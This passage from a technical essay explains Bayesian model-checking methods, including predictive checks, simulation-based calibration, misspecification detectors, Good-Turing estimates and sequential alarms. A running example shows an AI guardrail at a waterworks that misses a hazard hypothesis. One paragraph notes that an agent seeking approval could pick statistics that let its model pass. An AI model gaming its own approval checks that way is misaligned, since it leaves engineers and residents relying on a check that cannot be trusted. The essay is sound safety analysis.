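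Even Gelman considers the posterior predictive check useless in his other 2013 example. A dataset should have 1,000 values, but only 10 are known. The computer fills in the other 990 from the fitted model, then checks whether the full set is lopsided. Since 99 per cent of the values come from the model, the full set fits it even if the ten real values clearly don't. A waterworks guardrail could make this mistake if it used A and B to fill in the state of the crust along miles of unseen pipe, then checked A and B against the completed map.

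The usual remedy is to test the model on data that didn't help to fit it.

| Check | Fitted to | Tested on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | All readings | The same readings | Too lenient |
| Split or holdout | Some of the readings | The rest | Fewer readings for each task |
| Leave-one-out | All readings but one, in turn | The one left out | The results depend on each other |
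| Sequential | All earlier readings | The next reading | The readings need an order |

*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) explains the split version as a form of Box's check, in which the posterior from the first part of the data serves as the prior for the second. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, proved that, given enough data, this version raises false alarms at the stated rate. But it can still miss errors. By their formula, if readings vary twice as much as the model assumes, a check of the average reading at the 5 per cent level detects the error only about a third of the time, no matter how many readings there are. They avoid this problem by dividing the data into many parts, checking each separately and testing whether the p-values are evenly spread.

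Leave-one-out checks fit the model to almost all the data, but every reading helps to fit the model that predicts the others. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, proved that the resulting dependence is not negligible in finite samples. Standard tests ignore it and therefore reject models less often than they should. The tests that Tesso and Vehtari propose account for it, and they detected faulty models much more often.

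### Is model checking Bayesian?

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that model checking lies outside Bayesian updating. Someone who only updates can never come to believe anything that the prior excludes, so the person using the model has to test it by other means. Gelman and Shalizi assume from the start that their models are false and want to know which errors matter.

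One example is a study of how income affects American votes. The first model assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs comparing the model with the survey data showed that this was wrong. A larger model then showed that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The first model's posterior could not have shown that the effect varied by state, because none of its hypotheses allowed it to.

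Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that people should look for such misfits but thinks they should then fit a larger model instead of relying on the p-value. He fitted a straight line to 50 data points that visibly curved. A statistic designed to measure the curve gave a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line. He then fitted a model with an extra term for curvature, which had a 95 per cent posterior probability of being between 0.20 and 0.26. Kruschke had generated the data from a curve, so the larger model was right. He also warns that analysts who want to keep a model can stop at the first statistic that doesn't reject it. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also accept Gelman and Shalizi's criticism of relying on the posterior alone, but defend a fully Bayesian form of model checking.

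Kruschke's method worked because he had seen the curve and could write a term for it. The equivalent at the waterworks would be adding C, which nobody has thought of, but a predictive check can at least stop the town from trusting A and B. His warning about statistics still applies, so engineers should choose the statistics before seeing the results, and the agent seeking approval for its actions should have no say in the choice.

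### Readings that cannot reveal C

All these checks need data to which the missing hypothesis and the listed ones assign different probabilities. Hypotheses A, B and C are about the new disinfectant. Under the old one, the crust is intact in all three, so they can give the same probabilities to every lead reading taken before the switch. If they do, any statistic calculated from those readings has the same p-value whether or not C is on the list. The records as a whole favour A over C because of other entries, such as notes on how the crust responded to earlier changes in the water.

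A well-calibrated check of those readings at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting the list without C, whether or not C is true. As Gelman and Shalizi explain, passing a test supports a model only if a false model would probably have failed. The other records slightly favour leaving C out. They are about 27 per cent more probable under a list of only A and B than under the full list, so the model scores better on Box's measure without C.

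Data can also make people doubt a true hypothesis. This could happen with the two definitions of harm from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues. For the waterworks, these were lead in the water and a lead reading on the plant's meter.

Suppose the meter breaks and shows zero every day, although there is lead in the water. The guardrail's data about harm come from the meter, so they now match the second hypothesis. If the first hypothesis gives a daily zero a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.99, each day multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about five, and ten days multiply them by nearly nine million. A predictive check would reject the correct definition of harm and pass the wrong one. To find the error, the town would need a measurement that doesn't depend on the meter, such as an outside laboratory's test of a water sample.

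### Checks on the sampler

If C is in the prior and only the sampler misses it, engineers can look for the fault with simulated data. In simulation-based calibration, they draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate records from it, and run the sampler on those records. They know which hypothesis produced them, so they can check the sampler's answer. Over many repetitions, hypotheses to which the sampler assigns a probability of 30 per cent should be true 30 per cent of the time.

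C has a prior of 0.25, so 20 simulations would have a 99.7 per cent chance of including it at least once. The sampler would never produce C, even from records that C had generated, so the engineer would notice the fault without having thought of C beforehand. This improves on checks that use only the sampler's own draws, and it is possible because drawing from a prior is usually much easier than drawing from a posterior.

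The check works less well for hypotheses with small priors. If C took 20 bits to describe, 1,000 simulations would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, and if C's prior were zero, they would never include it. The result is also an average over many simulated towns, so the sampler could do well overall and badly on this town's records. In the basic version, a sampler that ignored the records and always drew from the prior would pass. Checking the likelihoods of the draws as well fixes this problem.

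An amortized sampler has a further problem because it learns from simulated records, and real records may look different from anything in its training. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of inference, explains that the network's output may then drift away from the posterior implied by its own model and towards patterns it learned in training. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) warns that such methods may "fail sharply" when the model is wrong. *BayesFlow 2* describes including corrupted data in the simulations as one precaution, which makes the network less accurate but much more robust to misleading data.

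Misspecification detectors look for a gap between real and simulated records. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), a network compresses each dataset into a few numbers, and the detector measures how far the numbers for the real data are from those for simulated data. When the task was to infer two averages, two numbers per dataset were enough, but a detector using only those two missed that the model had the wrong kind of noise, while one using more numbers than the task required caught it. A guardrail network trained only to estimate harm might likewise discard whatever in the records would show that its model is wrong. Even if the network kept that information, the detector would find nothing unusual at the waterworks before the switch, because the old records look like the simulated ones.

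*Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) recommends comparing the network with a more accurate sampler on a few cases. This would expose the missing C if the sampler found it.

Engineers can also test these checks by withholding known hazards, a method that could also measure the success rate of a harm search. They would simulate records in which a withheld hazard is real and see whether an alarm sounds. If it sounds for every hazard in a random sample of 59 withheld hazards, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it would catch at least 95 per cent of hazards of that kind. As with the harm search, the result is weaker evidence about hazards nobody knows.

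### Estimating how much is unseen

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two independently trained samplers would allow a similar estimate. If one finds 40 plausible hypotheses, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20, or 100. Together the samplers have found 70, so about 30 are missing.

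The method assumes that a hypothesis found by one sampler is no more likely to be found by the other. Suppose there are 100 plausible hypotheses, but both samplers can reach only the same 50. Each finds 40 of these, and 32 are on both lists. The estimated total is then 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. Together the samplers have found 48, so the estimate implies that two are missing, when 52 are. In the waterworks example, two samplers that each find only A and B would give an estimate of two hypotheses, with none missing.

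The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, requires only one sampler. It puts the chance that the next draw will be something new at the number of hypotheses seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 30 hypotheses have each turned up once in 1,000 draws, the next draw has about a 3 per cent chance of being new. After n draws, the quantity it estimates is the sum over all hypotheses of

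q(h) × (1 − q(h))^n

where q(h) is the probability that the sampler draws h. The second factor is the chance that h hasn't turned up yet. The guardrail needs to know how much of the posterior is unseen, and for that the sum must use the posterior as its weight:

P(h | D) × (1 − q(h))^n

For C, q(h) is zero, so C adds nothing to the first sum and 0.05 to the second. In 1,000 draws, the waterworks sampler produces about 737 As and 263 Bs. No hypothesis appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. This is correct for the sampler, which will never draw anything new, but C still holds 5 per cent of the posterior. An engineer can use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop drawing from a sampler, but not to decide whether to trust it.

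### An alarm that runs continuously

Once the plant is using the new disinfectant, the hypotheses disagree about what will happen next, and a sequential check can compare each prediction with the result. The guardrail gets a rival, a flexible predictor that has no theory of pipes and simply learns from what has happened so far. A score starts at 1, and after each observation the computer multiplies it by

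rival's probability of the observation / guardrail's probability of the observation

If the guardrail's probabilities are correct, the expected value of this ratio is 1, by the same cancellation as in the proof of Lemma 4.1, so the score is a test martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one. By Ville's inequality, the score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, so an alarm set at 100 can run for years without exceeding that chance of a false alarm. Independent weekly checks at the 1 per cent level would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 weeks.

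Suppose the guardrail gives B a probability close to 1 and predicts that a fifth of the weekly pipe inspections will find loose crust. The rival uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of loose crust as the number of finds plus one, divided by the number of inspections plus two. This estimate requires no explanation of why the crust is loose. If 14 of the first 28 inspections find loose crust, the score is about 119, and the alarm sounds.

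A rival can also start too early. If it gives lead some chance of appearing every day, its score falls a little with each clean reading, and after a hundred of them it takes much stronger evidence to raise the alarm. Engineers know the date of the switch, so they can start a fresh score that day.

When the alarm sounds, the evidence counts against the whole list of hypotheses, so moving probability from B to A isn't enough. By Bailey and Box's rule, the guardrail should stop relying on its posterior. That means refusing new or irreversible actions, returning to a way of running the plant that has a long safe record, and calling in the engineers. The guardrail can't refuse everything, because the town needs water. It could return to the old disinfectant, warn residents not to drink from the tap, and send samples to a laboratory in case a faulty sensor caused the alarm.

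The engineers can then look for a hypothesis that explains the surprise, as Kruschke recommends. They should test it on new readings before the guardrail uses it to approve anything, because a hypothesis invented to explain the old readings will fit them.

But people may already have been harmed by the time the alarm sounds. Suppose the town has 20 districts and switches them one at a time. Without C among its hypotheses, the guardrail gives lead in the first district a probability of 0.0018. The rival always gives it 0.1, so if lead appears, the score rises to about 56. The guardrail then raises its probability for B, and its probability of lead in the next district becomes 0.0028. Lead there would take the score to about 2,000, well above the alarm threshold. If C is true and each switch has an independent 80 per cent chance of contaminating a district, the alarm sounds after two or three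 switches on average. By then two districts have had lead in their water, and the alarm protects the remaining 17 or so.

Inspecting the crust might reveal the problem before lead reaches the taps, if someone has arranged inspections. A trial on a disconnected pipe could reveal it before anyone drinks the water. If the town switches every district on the same day without a trial, the first readings that could reveal the missing hypothesis come from taps everyone is already using.
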